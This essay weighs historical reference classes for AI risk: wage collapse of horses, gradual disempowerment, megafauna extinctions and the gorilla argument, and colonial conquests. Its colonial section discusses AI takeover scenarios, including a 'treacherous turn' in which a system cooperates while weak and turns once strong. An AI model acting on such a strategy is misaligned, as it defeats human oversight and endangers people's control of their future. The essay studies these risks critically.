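Industrialisation also increased demand for horses at first, because railways carried goods between towns and horses hauled them to and from the stations. Then lorries and tractors took over the hauling and ploughing, and there was little other work for horses. People who prefer this comparison think human wages could also rise for a time and then collapse.

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models such a path. At first computers do only the few jobs in which they have the greatest advantage, and they raise the value of the work that people still do. Eventually they do most jobs, and wages can fall as fast as computer prices. His 2008 article compares tasks to a landscape and machines to a rising sea. The ground is highest where humans have the greatest advantage. When the sea covers some low ground, the remaining land often becomes more valuable.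 Mass production of cars, for example, lowered the pay of stable hands but raised that of car designers. But many human jobs might lie at about the same height, in which case a small further rise in the sea would flood them all at once.

Recent models differ on whether AI would lower wages. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), the effect depends on how easily employers can substitute AI for workers. At the levels of substitutability economists have estimated so far, AI raises wages, but labour's share of income falls because output grows faster still. Those estimates come from an economy in which people still do most of the work, so they may not hold for AI that matches human experts at most intellectual tasks.

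*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) describes an example where wages fall even though people remain better than AI at individual tasks. A firm of AI workers produces more per worker as it grows because they coordinate so well, while adding people to a firm makes coordination worse. Large AI firms can then undercut firms that employ people and drive them out of business, and wages drop to whatever people could get without those jobs. The example uses invented values, so it shows only that being better at the work need not protect a person's pay.

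Unlike horses, people can learn new trades, own property and vote. Horses became rarer because their owners bred fewer of them, and nobody has that kind of control over human births. If wages did collapse, people would have to rely on property and political rights instead.

### The argument of "Gradual Disempowerment"

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that those other protections also depend on human labour. People influence economies and governments deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also because both need people to function. About 60% of American national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of output, so firms mostly make what people want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator has to worry that his troops will refuse an order. The paper cites the sociologist Charles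 Tilly, who argued that this reliance helped make states more responsive to their citizens.

On this view, the industrial revolution turned out well for workers because companies and governments still depended on their work. Machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and people moved to tasks that machines could not do. AI might take over those tasks as well. A company that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to companies that didn't, and a government that kept people in its army and civil service would fear falling behind its rivals. This could happen without any AI system plotting against humans. People might remain well off while losing influence, or they might eventually be unable to afford land and energy that AI systems could use more profitably.

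The paper cites rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue, as evidence that governments behave differently when they don't need their citizens' work. Their rulers depend less on taxpayers and can use the money to keep the army and the wealthy loyal. Norway is an exception. It was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can outlast some of the conditions that produced them. But Norway still taxes its people and needs them to work, so its example doesn't show what would happen if they had nothing to contribute.

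Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. He argues that the feedback loops they describe only make matters worse, whereas people who saw the danger would organise against it. British history partly supports him, because workers broke machines, formed illegal unions and campaigned for the vote. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they expect people to lose leverage as AI replaces them. If both are right, opposition would have its best chance early, while employers and governments still need people. Jedlička adds that the mere expectation of advanced AI could set off major social conflict, so resistance might be dangerous too.

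### Whether ownership would protect people

Another reply is that people could live on what they own. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that wages would end but predicts that some humans would keep their capital and earn a large income from it. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson similarly expected the wealth of people who own land or machine businesses to grow about as fast as the economy, so that even a small part of it could support humans comfortably. Those who own little would still need gifts or state support.

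This reply assumes that AI systems or whoever controls them would respect human property. *The case for AI property rights* argues that they might, because if a group of AIs seized what humans own, every other AI would fear being next, which would discourage work and investment. Similarly, the other 49 states could amend the constitution and take Alaska's private and state property, worth about $1 trillion, but they don't. *AI Rights for Human Safety* is less optimistic about present law. In its models, humans and AIs each do best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, even though the conflict would be harmful. It proposes giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue, so that both sides would gain more from trade than from conflict.

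Hanson also argued that robots would be unlikely to exterminate people they traded and worked with every day, because wars usually break out between separate nations or ethnic groups. Integration is weaker protection than this suggests. German Jews were well integrated into the economy in 1933, and the Nazis still murdered many of them.

Owners can also keep their property but lose control. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said he saw no clear reason why AI should redistribute more wealth than other large social changes. The industrial revolution itself redistributed a good deal. In 1780, British landowners held much of the country's wealth and dominated Parliament. Nobody confiscated their estates, and Allen's figures show that real rents rose slowly until the late nineteenth century. But rent became a smaller share of national income because most of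 the growth was in industry, and landowners gradually lost their hold on government too.

The same could happen to human owners in general. Suppose people initially own everything, their assets grow by 20% a year, and the whole economy grows by 25% a year because AI-run firms keep some of their profits. After fifty years, people would be about 9,000 times richer but would own only 13% of the economy. If the other 87% gave AI systems control over the future, people would be disempowered despite their wealth.

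Kulveit and colleagues think that this comfort might not last either. Markets could move too fast for human owners to follow, leaving them with legal titles but little control. If the state taxed AI firms and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Property rights also protect owners only if they are enforced, and by then AI might be doing much of the work of the courts, the police and the army.

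Not every seizure makes other owners afraid. When Henry VIII took the English monasteries' land in the 1530s, landowners went on buying and selling estates, many of them monastic, because they could see that he had singled out the Church. AIs might likewise be able to take human property without threatening one another's. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Filan and Assadi, who defends the property argument, discuss a harsher example. British settlers in Tasmania respected one another's property but not the land of the people already living there.

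## The arrival of a more capable species

As humans spread across the world, they took the land and prey they wanted, and many of the largest animals died out. Property law has never protected wild animals, which own no property and cannot sue. Some people who worry about advanced AI think humans could end up in the animals' position. The record of extinctions is long and well studied, but the extinction rate ranges from under 2% to nearly 90%, depending on which animals and years are counted. The record also consists largely of the effects of one newcomer, *Homo sapiens*, on other species.

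### The argument from gorillas

The best-known version of this comparison is in *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He starts from the premise that humanity owes its dominant position to some abilities that human brains have and other animals' brains lack. If machines surpassed human brains in general intelligence, he argues, they could become extremely powerful, possibly beyond human control. Just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, the fate of humans would depend on the machines.

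The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. In a 2019 passage reprinted in *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, by the research group AI Impacts, he defines it as the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside much more intelligent machines. AI Impacts takes human dominance to mean that when humans and other animals want the same land, the humans usually get it.

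These short versions leave out why the machines would use their power against people. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, supplies the missing steps and calls the result the second species argument:

1. People will build AI systems that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those systems will be autonomous agents with long-term, large-scale goals.
3. By default, their goals will conflict with what people want, because human desires are complicated and developers have poor tools for shaping an AI system's goals.
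4. The systems will gain control of humanity's future through better intelligence, technology and coordination.

Ngo is most confident in step 1, then 4, then 3, and least confident in 2. This ranking matters when animals are the reference class, because what happened to gorillas is mainly evidence about step 4, since humans already had goals when they met other species. Ngo says that intelligence would have got humans nowhere without a strong drive to survive and prosper, and he concedes that his case for expecting large-scale goals in AI may lean too heavily on human psychology.

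The argument also concludes that humans would lose control, which need not mean that they would die. Among animals, the rates of extinction and disempowerment are very different. AI Impacts adds that the future would lose most of its value if humans lost control, but that claim needs a separate defence because it depends on what the AI systems would do with their control.

### Extinctions after humans arrived

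*Megafauna biomass tradeoff as a driver of Quaternary and future extinctions* (Barnosky, 2008) counts losses among mammals heavier than 44 kg, roughly the weight of a sheep. Half of these species and two thirds of the genera (groups of closely related species) died out between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago. Losses were heaviest on continents where the animals had never met any kind of human. Australia lost 88% of its large-mammal genera, South America 83% and North America 72%. Eurasia lost 35%, and Africa, where humans evolved, lost 21%.

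Larger species were much more likely to die out. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024) report in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* that only 11 of 57 species of plant-eating land mammal weighing a tonne or more survived to AD 1000, while very few species between 1 and 9 kg died out. Large animals breed slowly, so hunters can eventually wipe out a species by killing slightly more each year than it can replace.

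The recent record looks much milder if one counts all mammals. Since 1500, roughly 80 of more than 5,500 known species have died out. More may follow. Barnosky estimates that 25% of mammal species face some risk of extinction, and Svenning and colleagues put the share at about 47% for species of 10 kg or more.

| Animals counted | Period | Share that died out |
|---|---|---|
| Large-mammal genera in Australia | From about 50,000 years ago | 88% |
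| Plant-eating land mammals of a tonne or more | Late Quaternary, to AD 1000 | 81% |
| Mammal genera over 44 kg, worldwide | 50,000 to 3,000 years ago | About 67% |
| Mammal species over 44 kg, worldwide | 50,000 to 3,000 years ago | About 50% |
| Large-mammal genera in Africa | From about 50,000 years ago | 21% |
| All mammal species | Since 1500 | Under 2% |

It is hard to say which row a forecaster should use. Humans weigh more than 44 kg, so they belong with the large mammals, but size mattered because of hunting and slow breeding. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* turns such figures into starting probabilities for AI, which range from 0 to 67% within this class alone.

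The length of the period matters too. Losing half of all large species over 47,000 years is a loss of about 0.15% of the remaining species per century. Losses among all mammals since 1500 are nearly 0.3% per century, so the row with the smallest total loss in the table has the faster average rate. Averages also hide bursts of extinction. The moa, a group of giant flightless birds in New Zealand, died out within about two centuries of the first people's arrival. In South America, by contrast, the sites where people killed large mammals span about 10,000 years. For most continents, the loss in the first century after a newcomer arrives is much lower than the eventual loss. Neither figure translates easily to AI, which might act much faster than Stone Age hunters.

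Island birds provide evidence about newcomers other than humans. Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues (2004), in *Avian extinction and mammalian introductions on oceanic islands*, compared 220 islands and found that bird species were more likely to have disappeared from islands where more species of foreign predatory mammal had settled after European colonisation. The effect was stronger for birds found only on islands. This is a correlation, and Atkinson (1996), in *Introductions of wildlife as a cause of species extinctions*, warns that the effects of introduced animals are hard to separate from other causes. Settlers who brought rats and cats often cleared the forest as well. The study is also weak evidence about intelligence, since a rat can destroy a colony of ground-nesting birds without outwitting them if they have no defence against rats.

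The mammal counts of Svenning and colleagues leave out other kinds of human, the animals most like us. At least three were alive when modern humans began to spread out of Africa: the Neanderthals, the Denisovans and the small *Homo floresiensis* of Indonesia. All three are now extinct, which gives a Jeffreys estimate of 88% for the extinction rate. But nobody knows how far modern humans caused these extinctions, and Neanderthals and Denisovans also had children with modern humans, so some of their DNA survives in people today.

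### Survival without control

Most mammal species have survived humans, but few large ones have kept their numbers. In *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, Bergman and colleagues (2023) estimated the past numbers of 139 surviving large species from their DNA, which varies less when few animals have been breeding. They found that 91% of the species had declined. They also estimate that the total number of large animals, their combined weight and the energy they use have each fallen by 92–95% over the past 50,000 years.

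Someone who treats a lasting decline as a sign of lost control would count roughly 95% of large mammals as disempowered, since half died out and about nine tenths of the rest declined. This uses the word loosely, because a gorilla population never planned its future or governed itself, and its fate depended on food, disease and predators before humans came. It lost habitat and safety. People would also lose the ability to make laws and plans for themselves, so the animal record may understate what disempowerment would mean for humans.

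The great apes show how dependence on humans works in practice. EncycloReader's *Gorilla* lists both gorilla species as Critically Endangered, the last category before extinction in the wild. The three orangutan species are in the same category, and chimpanzees and bonobos are one step below it. The Jane Goodall Institute's *Lost in the Mist* reports that eastern gorillas lost 70% of their population in about two decades, largely because of hunting around mines, the break-up of forests and the wildlife trade. Mountain gorillas, a branch of the same species, have instead grown from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than 1,000, because rangers guard them and vets treat them. Both the decline and the recovery depended on what people wanted, which is very close to what Bostrom meant.

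Other recoveries have followed the same pattern. Svenning and colleagues report that since the 1960s Europe's wolf population has grown by more than 1,800% and its bison population by more than 16,000%, which they credit to greater public tolerance. Some people now want governments to cull the recovering animals, so the wolves' future still depends on a human decision.

A species can also be numerous without controlling its own future. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, died out, but more than a billion cattle are alive today. People decide where these cattle live, when they breed and when they die. If AI systems kept eight billion humans on similar terms, humans would not be extinct, but they would have completely lost control of their future.

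### Whether intelligence explains human dominance

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith takes AI risk seriously but doubts that the comparison can prove much. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. If each gain in intelligence brought more control over other species, chimpanzees should have at least a little control over mice. AI Impacts adds that elephants are more intelligent than moths but don't dominate them, and that calculators are better at arithmetic than any person but don't dominate anyone.

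One can reply that control begins only above some threshold, perhaps when a species can invent tools and pass them on. The extinction record fits this reasonably well. Barnosky notes that earlier human species lived alongside large mammals for at least 400,000 years without causing significant extinctions. In Australia, extinctions intensified within a few thousand years of modern humans' arrival.

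But if only modern humans have crossed the threshold, as this reply holds, then the record contains many victims of a single newcomer. Barnosky's 178 or more extinct species make it very likely that human hunters arriving on a new continent will wipe out large animals, but they are little evidence about what a different kind of newcomer might do. The Jeffreys formula would treat them as 178 separate cases and give a far more confident answer than the evidence supports.

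AI Impacts also suggests that humans may owe their dominance more to shared knowledge, stored in culture and tools, than to individual brains. Carlsmith notes that a single uneducated human without help would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. This weakens the claim that a clever machine would automatically become powerful, but the worry remains because AI systems could also form groups and use technology, and language models already learn from a vast amount of human writing. Such AI systems would start with much of humanity's knowledge but without its farms, factories and armies. They would have to be given control of these, or take it, to reach the position humans hold over gorillas.

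In a 2024 essay, Carlsmith still recommends the comparison to anyone who has only two sentences to explain AI risk, though he calls it "very far from airtight". He bases his own estimate of the risk on a six-premise argument about how people will build and use AI systems, not on how many animal species have gone extinct.

### Hunting, habitat and climate

Humans killed large animals mainly for food, cleared forests for farms and spread diseases. One could object that AI systems would have no reason to do the same, since they do not eat. Some of the harm to apes also did not require a more intelligent species, such as the deaths of many western gorillas from Ebola.

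The decline of eastern gorillas answers part of this objection. Hardly anyone wants gorillas to disappear, but miners who come for metal hunt nearby animals, and farmers clear the forest for land. The harm is a side effect of people using the gorillas' habitat for other purposes. Carlsmith argues that power would help capable agents achieve many different objectives, so a conflict with humans would not require hunger or hatred. Data centres and power stations also need land, water and energy.

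This answer supports the general worry but not the specific numbers. Half of the large mammals died out because of how humans used them and how slowly they bred. If AI systems harmed people by competing for energy or by attacking them deliberately, neither the half nor the two-thirds figure would apply, because a different cause would produce a different death rate. The gorilla comparison can make it reasonable to ask what goals powerful AI systems would have and what resources they would use, but answering those questions requires evidence about AI.

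Researchers also disagree about how many of the losses humans caused. Barnosky blames human population growth combined with rapid climate change at the end of the last ice age. *Quantitative global analysis of the role of climate and people* (2012) compared extinctions on five landmasses and reached a similar conclusion, since models that included both human arrival and climate fitted best. Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014), in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, used country-level records of large mammals and found that the severity of the losses followed the history of human settlement.

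Svenning and colleagues likewise conclude that climate had little to do with the extinctions. Their strongest argument is that large mammals had already lived through many ice ages, some colder than the last, without comparable losses. The timing also supports their conclusion. Extinctions were concentrated between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago in Australia but happened only about 600 years ago in New Zealand. On landmasses that no earlier kind of human had reached, the well-dated extinctions fall around or after the arrival of modern humans. Horses did well when people brought them back to North America, which suggests that the climate there had not become unsuitable for them.

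Humans still look like the main cause of the extinctions, though some evidence points the other way. Archaeologists have found no sites in Australia where people killed the extinct animals. In South America, by Barnosky's dates, people had been present for more than 3,000 years when the extinctions began, and the climate was warming at the time. The 2014 analysis and the 2024 review also share an author, Jens-Christian Svenning, so they are not fully independent. But even if climate caused half of the losses, humans would have wiped out a quarter of all large species. Halving the estimate in this way changes it much less than counting all mammals since 1500 instead of large mammals.

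### A newcomer that people build

Carlsmith gives more weight to a different objection, that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build AI systems and how much power they give them. Bostrom also grants this, writing that humanity's one advantage is that "we get to make the first move".

People have shaped some species on purpose. Breeders have spent thousands of years selecting dogs, sheep and cattle for docility, and none of these animals has taken control from people. This is encouraging evidence that a maker can shape the behaviour of what it makes. But every domestic animal is less intelligent than its breeder. Someone who expects AI to stay below human level can rely on this evidence, but the gorilla argument is about machines that surpass that level.

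People have also released animals for a purpose and then failed to control the results. From the 1880s, settlers in New Zealand brought in stoats to reduce rabbit numbers. The stoats also ate native birds, and they are still there. The settlers chose the species, the place and the date, and some naturalists had warned them. Atkinson uses case histories of introduced animals to show how hard it is to predict what a newcomer will do, and he regards the problem as mainly one of human attitudes. Making the first move is therefore much less useful if people cannot foresee its effects or do not heed warnings. Unlike the settlers, AI developers can test a system and change it before release. How much this helps depends on whether the system behaves the same way after release as it did in tests, and the stoat case provides no evidence about that.

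Bostrom tells a fable about sparrows who go looking for an owl chick to raise as their servant. He leaves it unfinished but implies that it will end badly for the sparrows. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a post on the EA Forum, replies that there are many other analogies, such as mutualism, in which two species each provide something the other needs. The post accepts that the owl may turn out to be the right comparison and says that the question is how likely each comparison is to be right. Counting mutualistic species would not settle this, because most of them have complementary abilities, whereas a sufficiently capable AI system might not need anything that people could provide.

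A partnership between species can break down when one partner stops needing the other. In parts of Africa, a wild bird called the greater honeyguide leads people to bees' nests, and they break the nests open, take the honey and leave wax for the bird. Where people have begun to buy sugar or keep their own bees, they have less reason to follow the bird, and in some places the partnership has largely lapsed. The birds survived because they could find food without human help.

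## Contact between technologically unequal societies

Unlike moas or gorillas, the peoples whom Europeans met after 1492 made treaties, copied weapons, recruited allies and tried to work out what the newcomers wanted. Some people therefore regard colonial contact as the closest precedent for advanced AI, because both sides were intelligent, had aims and could bargain. The outcomes also varied more than in the record of extinctions, since some societies kept their independence and others lost it within two years. But the best-known cases come from the Americas, where conquest was unusually fast and deadly.

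### Three small expeditions

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) is the best-known version of the argument. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro led the Spaniards who brought down the Aztec and Inca empires, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo argues that all three took over large regions despite starting with far less power than the people who lived there. He was responding to other researchers who thought nobody could take over the world without first having more power than everyone else combined.

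Cortés set out in 1519 with six hundred men, sixteen horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, a textbook chapter. Pizarro had fewer than 200 men when he ambushed the Inca ruler Atahualpa, who had an army of about 40,000 nearby, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers. He came from a small country at a time when Europe had no obvious technological lead over India, China or the Middle East, yet by 1513 he held most of the ports he had wanted.

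Kokotajlo thinks that modest advantages in technology and strategy were enough for the invaders to win. They also found local allies and knew more about their opponents than their opponents knew about them. Cortés had taken part in the Spanish conquest of Cuba, while the Aztec ruler Moctezuma had only scattered reports of strange ships. Both Cortés and Pizarro seized a ruler after approaching him as guests or envoys. Kokotajlo sees a parallel with what AI researchers call a treacherous turn, in which a system cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to win.

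Kokotajlo warns that he is not a historian, that he had not studied the cases in detail and that they prove nothing about AI. The cases do show that a small group can sometimes take over a much larger society, but not how often this happens, because he picked three successes. Other European forces failed or were defeated. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, and four of them survived. Hernando de Soto's expedition of over 600 men travelled through what is now the south-eastern United States between 1539 and 1543 without conquering anything, and he and about half of his men died. In 1510 Khoikhoi herders at the Cape of Good Hope killed Francisco de Almeida, whom Afonso had just replaced as governor of Portuguese India, and about 60 of his companions.

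Afonso's success was also of a different kind. He took harbours that his ships could supply and defend, but he did not overthrow the large states inland.

### A count of countries

Estimating a base rate requires a list of cases that were not chosen for being dramatic. *Determinants and Economic Consequences of Colonization* (Ertan, Putterman and Fiszbein, 2012) provides one. It covers 111 present-day countries outside Europe, nearly all of those with more than half a million people, and records whether a western European power ruled most of the territory at some time between 1462 and 1945. It dates the start of colonial rule to the year in which the power controlled at least a fifth of the territory. The shares below come from this list.

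| What counts as losing independence | Countries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Western European rule at any time | 92 of 111 | 83% |
| The same, in Asia and Africa only | 62 of 81 | 77% |
| Western European, Russian or Japanese rule at any time | 101 of 111 | 91% |
| Western European rule by 1800 | 35 of 111 | 32% |
| The same, outside the Americas | 10 of 86 | 12% |
| Lasting displacement from power by settlers | 27 of 111 | 24% |

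Choosing what to count changes these shares far more than using the Jeffreys formula, which, with this many cases, changes each by less than one percentage point.

Europeans had colonised all 25 listed countries in the Americas by 1726. Elsewhere they had colonised only ten by 1800, and two of those, Cape Verde and Mauritius, had no inhabitants when Europeans arrived. A forecaster in 1800 who set the Americas aside as a special case would have put an African or Asian country's risk of being colonised at about 12%. By 1914 Europeans had colonised 70% of the listed countries outside the Americas. The earlier record was accurate, but industrial weapons and transport had since made colonisation easier.

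The last row of the table depends on what counts as lasting. It includes the Americas, Australia and New Zealand, where power after independence mostly went to the descendants of settlers, or of people the settlers had brought in as slaves or labourers. Bolivia fits this row poorly, because most people there have indigenous ancestors and voters elected an indigenous president in 2005. In the other colonised countries, foreign rule eventually ended. Ertan and colleagues estimate that colonial rule lasted 149 years on average across all 92 colonised countries, including those in the Americas, and ranged from 5 years in Ethiopia to 513 in Cape Verde.

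Using modern countries as the unit also distorts the count. Pizarro's victory over the Inca Empire appears at least three times, under Peru, Ecuador and Bolivia, while the hundreds of peoples who lived in what is now the United States appear once. Chile counts as colonised from 1540, although the Mapuche kept the Spanish out of much of the south and stayed independent until the Chilean army defeated them in the 1880s. The list also can't be used to measure how often peoples became extinct, because every entry is a country that exists today. The Beothuk of Newfoundland, whose last known member died in 1829, are counted only as part of Canada.

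### Societies that kept their independence

The societies that stayed independent tended to resemble Europe before contact. Ertan and colleagues score the technologies each territory had in 1500, including writing, ploughs, steel and firearms, on an index from 0 to 1. The average score is 0.23 for countries that Europeans colonised before 1842, 0.41 for those colonised later and 0.64 for those never colonised. The published version, *Who was colonized and when?* (Ertan, Fiszbein and Putterman, 2016), likewise finds that longer histories of farming and statehood made colonisation less likely.

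Technology only partly explains which countries were colonised. In the 2012 version, measures of early development account for about a quarter of the variation, while geography and disease alone account for about half. Countries farther from Europe by sea were less likely to be colonised, and a mile of overland travel protected a country more than ten times as much as a mile of ocean. The protection that distance gave has no clear equivalent for AI, since people already run it on computers all over the world.

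Malaria delayed the European colonisation of Africa but did not prevent it. Europeans traded on the coast for centuries but rarely got far inland, partly because so many of them died when they tried. They took control of most of the continent only after 1880. Strong states could also drive Europeans out, as the ruler of Oman did to the Portuguese in 1650.

Japan, Siam (now Thailand) and Ethiopia each had time to learn from contact. The Portuguese reached Japan in 1543 and sold guns to its rulers, who later expelled them and limited European trade to a few Dutch merchants at Nagasaki. When American warships forced the country open in 1853–54, Japan already had a literate population and a working state, and it industrialised within two generations. Siam signed unfavourable trade treaties and gave up large territories to France and Britain, but because the two were rivals, both found it useful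 to have an independent state between their colonies. Ethiopia bought modern rifles from several European countries, including Italy, and used them to defeat an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. Italy invaded again in 1935 and occupied the country until 1941.

The next table shows how far apart the outcomes can be. Its cases illustrate the range and are no guide to frequency.

| Society | Extinction of the people | Mass death | Loss of sovereignty | Adaptation |
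|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beothuk | By 1829, on the usual account | Yes | Yes | Withdrew inland, away from their fishing grounds |
| Central Mexico | No | At least 80% within about a century | From 1521 | Kept languages and some local self-government |
| Māori | No | Population fell by roughly half | From 1840 | Adopted muskets and built forts to resist artillery |
| Ethiopia | No | Famine of 1888–92 | 1936–41 | Bought modern weapons |
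| Siam | No | No | No, but lost territory | Made treaties and reformed the state |
| Japan | No | No | No | Industrialised |

Ethiopia shows that a society can suffer mass death without losing its sovereignty. Cattle imported by the Italians brought rinderpest, which killed most of the country's herds, and perhaps a third of the population died in the famine that followed. Ethiopia still defeated Italy at Adwa four years later and remained independent.

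### The fall of Tenochtitlan

The conquest of the Aztec capital is the case people cite most often, and the order of events helps to separate its causes. Cortés landed in 1519 and soon fought Tlaxcala, a state the Aztecs had surrounded but never conquered. The Tlaxcalans might have destroyed his force, but they decided to use it against the Aztecs. Several thousand of them went with him to Tenochtitlan, where he took Moctezuma hostage.

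In June 1520 the city's people rose up and drove the invaders out, killing hundreds of Spaniards and many more Tlaxcalans. By then Cortés had over a thousand Spanish soldiers, because he had won over the men of an expedition sent to arrest him. So horses, steel and cannon, even with some local help and a captive ruler, were not enough to hold the city. The survivors reached safety only because Tlaxcala took them in.

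Smallpox came to Mexico with that second expedition and struck Tenochtitlan in the autumn. It killed Cuitláhuac, Moctezuma's successor, after about 80 days in power. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* places the epidemic in 1521 and credits it as much as Spanish resources and strategy for the city's fall. But the disease also killed Tlaxcalans, including one of their leading lords. Most of the Spaniards had survived smallpox as children, so the epidemic weakened everyone else in the war relative to them.

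When Cortés returned to Tenochtitlan in 1521, he had about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies. Texcoco, formerly one of the Aztec empire's three ruling cities, had largely come over to his side. The allies did most of the fighting and carrying, and supplied the food. Thirteen small Spanish ships with cannon gave the attackers control of the lake around the city, which let them cut off its supplies. Tlaxcala had fought the Aztecs for decades without coming close to such a victory, so the Spanish technology clearly mattered, but it took a large army to exploit it.

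Older histories of the conquest of Mexico credited Spanish daring and superior weapons. From the 1960s historians gave much more weight to disease, and some now describe the war as one between Mexican states in which the Spaniards were a useful minority. Macmillan credits a combination of boldness, firepower, horses and divisions within the empires. These accounts conflict less if the fall of Tenochtitlan is treated separately from what followed. Spain's Indigenous allies explain much of the military victory, but not why Spain rather than Tlaxcala ended up ruling Mexico. The continuing arrival of Spaniards and the repeated epidemics among the Indigenous population seem more important to that outcome.

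Most of the deaths also came after the conquest. Estimates of central Mexico's population in 1519 run from about 5 million to 25 million, and by the early seventeenth century it had fallen to roughly 1 million, a drop of 80% to 96%. The epidemics that began in 1545 and 1576 were among the worst, and forced labour and hunger made people more vulnerable to them.

### Whether contact has become more peaceful

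Some scientists want to broadcast messages to extraterrestrials, on the assumption that any advanced civilisation must be peaceful. In a passage that Foresight Institute's *alien invasion* reproduces, Robin Hanson objected that this assumption was a theory about the inner workings of alien societies, and that the actual track record of contact between cultures, species and ecosystems was not encouraging.

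The passage came up again in 2010, in the comments under *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, a post on LessWrong. One critic said that one could as easily infer that any nearby aliens are environmentalists, since most stars seem untouched. Hanson answered that the obvious outside view of future contact was based on previous contact, though he accepted the untouched stars as weak evidence. The critic then asked why the obvious outside view was not based on a trend. He said that contact had become more peaceful as the parties' technology improved, which would suggest extremely peaceful aliens. He added that Hanson seemed to use similar reasoning to argue that AIs would trade with people.

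The critic did not himself believe the prediction of peaceful aliens. He was complaining that people search for a reference class that supports what they already think. Even so, the dates in Ertan and colleagues count against his trend towards peaceful contact for most of the period. Of the 92 colonised countries, 36 lost their independence between 1881 and 1912, when European technology was further ahead than ever before. The peaceful part of the trend begins after 1945, when the colonial powers gave up most of their empires. Since 1987, Brazil's official policy has been to leave isolated Amazonian peoples alone.

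Even now, good intentions don't make contact safe. After loggers met the Yora of the Peruvian Amazon in 1984, around half of the Yora are thought to have died within a few years, mostly from respiratory infections. If people became more peaceful because their moral and political views changed, that trend is weak evidence of how newcomers who might not share those views would behave.

### Which side AI would be on

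Disease is the largest obstacle to applying the record of the Spanish conquest of the Americas to AI. Smallpox spread without anyone planning it, and the Spaniards were mostly immune because they had grown up where it was common, whereas software carries no infections. An AI system might help design a pathogen that killed people and left machines unharmed, but the chance of that depends on biology and the system's aims, and the death toll in sixteenth-century Mexico is not evidence about either.

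A reader of Kokotajlo's essay raised this objection soon after it appeared. Kokotajlo replied that disease had not helped Afonso, or Europeans elsewhere in Asia, Africa and the Middle East, which suggested to him that disease was not strictly necessary for such conquests. The reader answered that Afonso had mostly captured trading ports and that successful military campaigns are common. Both points seem right. The Asian and African record shows that societies can lose their independence without an epidemic, but the large conquests there mostly took much longer and needed far more soldiers. The 77% from Asia and Africa is therefore a better starting point than anything from the Americas for estimating the risk of losing sovereignty to AI, and neither set of cases supports a high estimate for extinction.

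It is also unclear which party AI corresponds to. Kokotajlo compares it to the conquistadors, but Cortés came from outside, had a king and a supply of recruits overseas, and needed two interpreters to speak to Moctezuma. An AI system would start inside human society, with a good command of its languages and no homeland to send reinforcements. Its makers could also test it and switch it off, while the Aztecs had no such control over the Spanish. In some respects its position would be closer to that of the enslaved people of Haiti, who did the colony's work under their owners' control and overthrew them between 1791 and 1804.

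AI could instead be a weapon that one human society uses against another. The colonial record would then be evidence of how badly people with a large military advantage treat people without one. Some humans would still be in charge, however, so this would not be a case of humanity losing control.

The Tlaxcalans suggest how the second situation could turn into the first. They brought a dangerous newcomer into an existing war because they feared their old enemy more. Spain rewarded them with lighter taxes and considerable local self-government, which lasted for centuries, but they never regained their independence. A government that gave AI systems control of its army to defeat a rival would be taking a similar risk.

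The estimate then depends on whether humanity counts as one society or many. If it is one, it faces a single contact, and 77% or 83% could serve directly as a starting point. If it is many, humanity loses only if all of them do. With ten societies and an 80% risk for each, the chance that all ten fall would be about 11% if their fates were unrelated. But each conquest would give the newcomer more resources for the next, so the figure should lie between 11% and 80%.

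The societies that stayed independent through the colonial period also had rival newcomers to play off against each other. Siam had Britain and France, and Ethiopia could buy rifles from one European power to use against another. People might be able to do the same with competing AI systems, unless the systems found it easier to bargain among themselves.

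## The emergence of human intelligence as a single precedent

The histories of gorillas and the Aztecs show what can happen to a group when a more powerful one arrives. Some people look instead at how humans became powerful. In this comparison, AI developers and their training methods take the place of natural selection, and AI takes the place of humans. The comparison bears on how suddenly AI might become much more capable and whether it would pursue the goals its developers intended. It includes only one case, and it provides no count of deaths or conquests because natural selection is a process with no interests to harm.

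### Small changes in brains, large changes in ability

Yudkowsky (2013) sets out the argument about speed in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he asks how much an AI system could gain by using its intelligence to improve itself. He compares this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the reactor led, on average, to k new ones, and the reaction grew only if k was above 1. Fermi's reactor reached a k of 1.0006, and its radiation doubled every two minutes until he shut it down. The equivalent question for AI is whether each improvement leads to further improvements that are at least as large.

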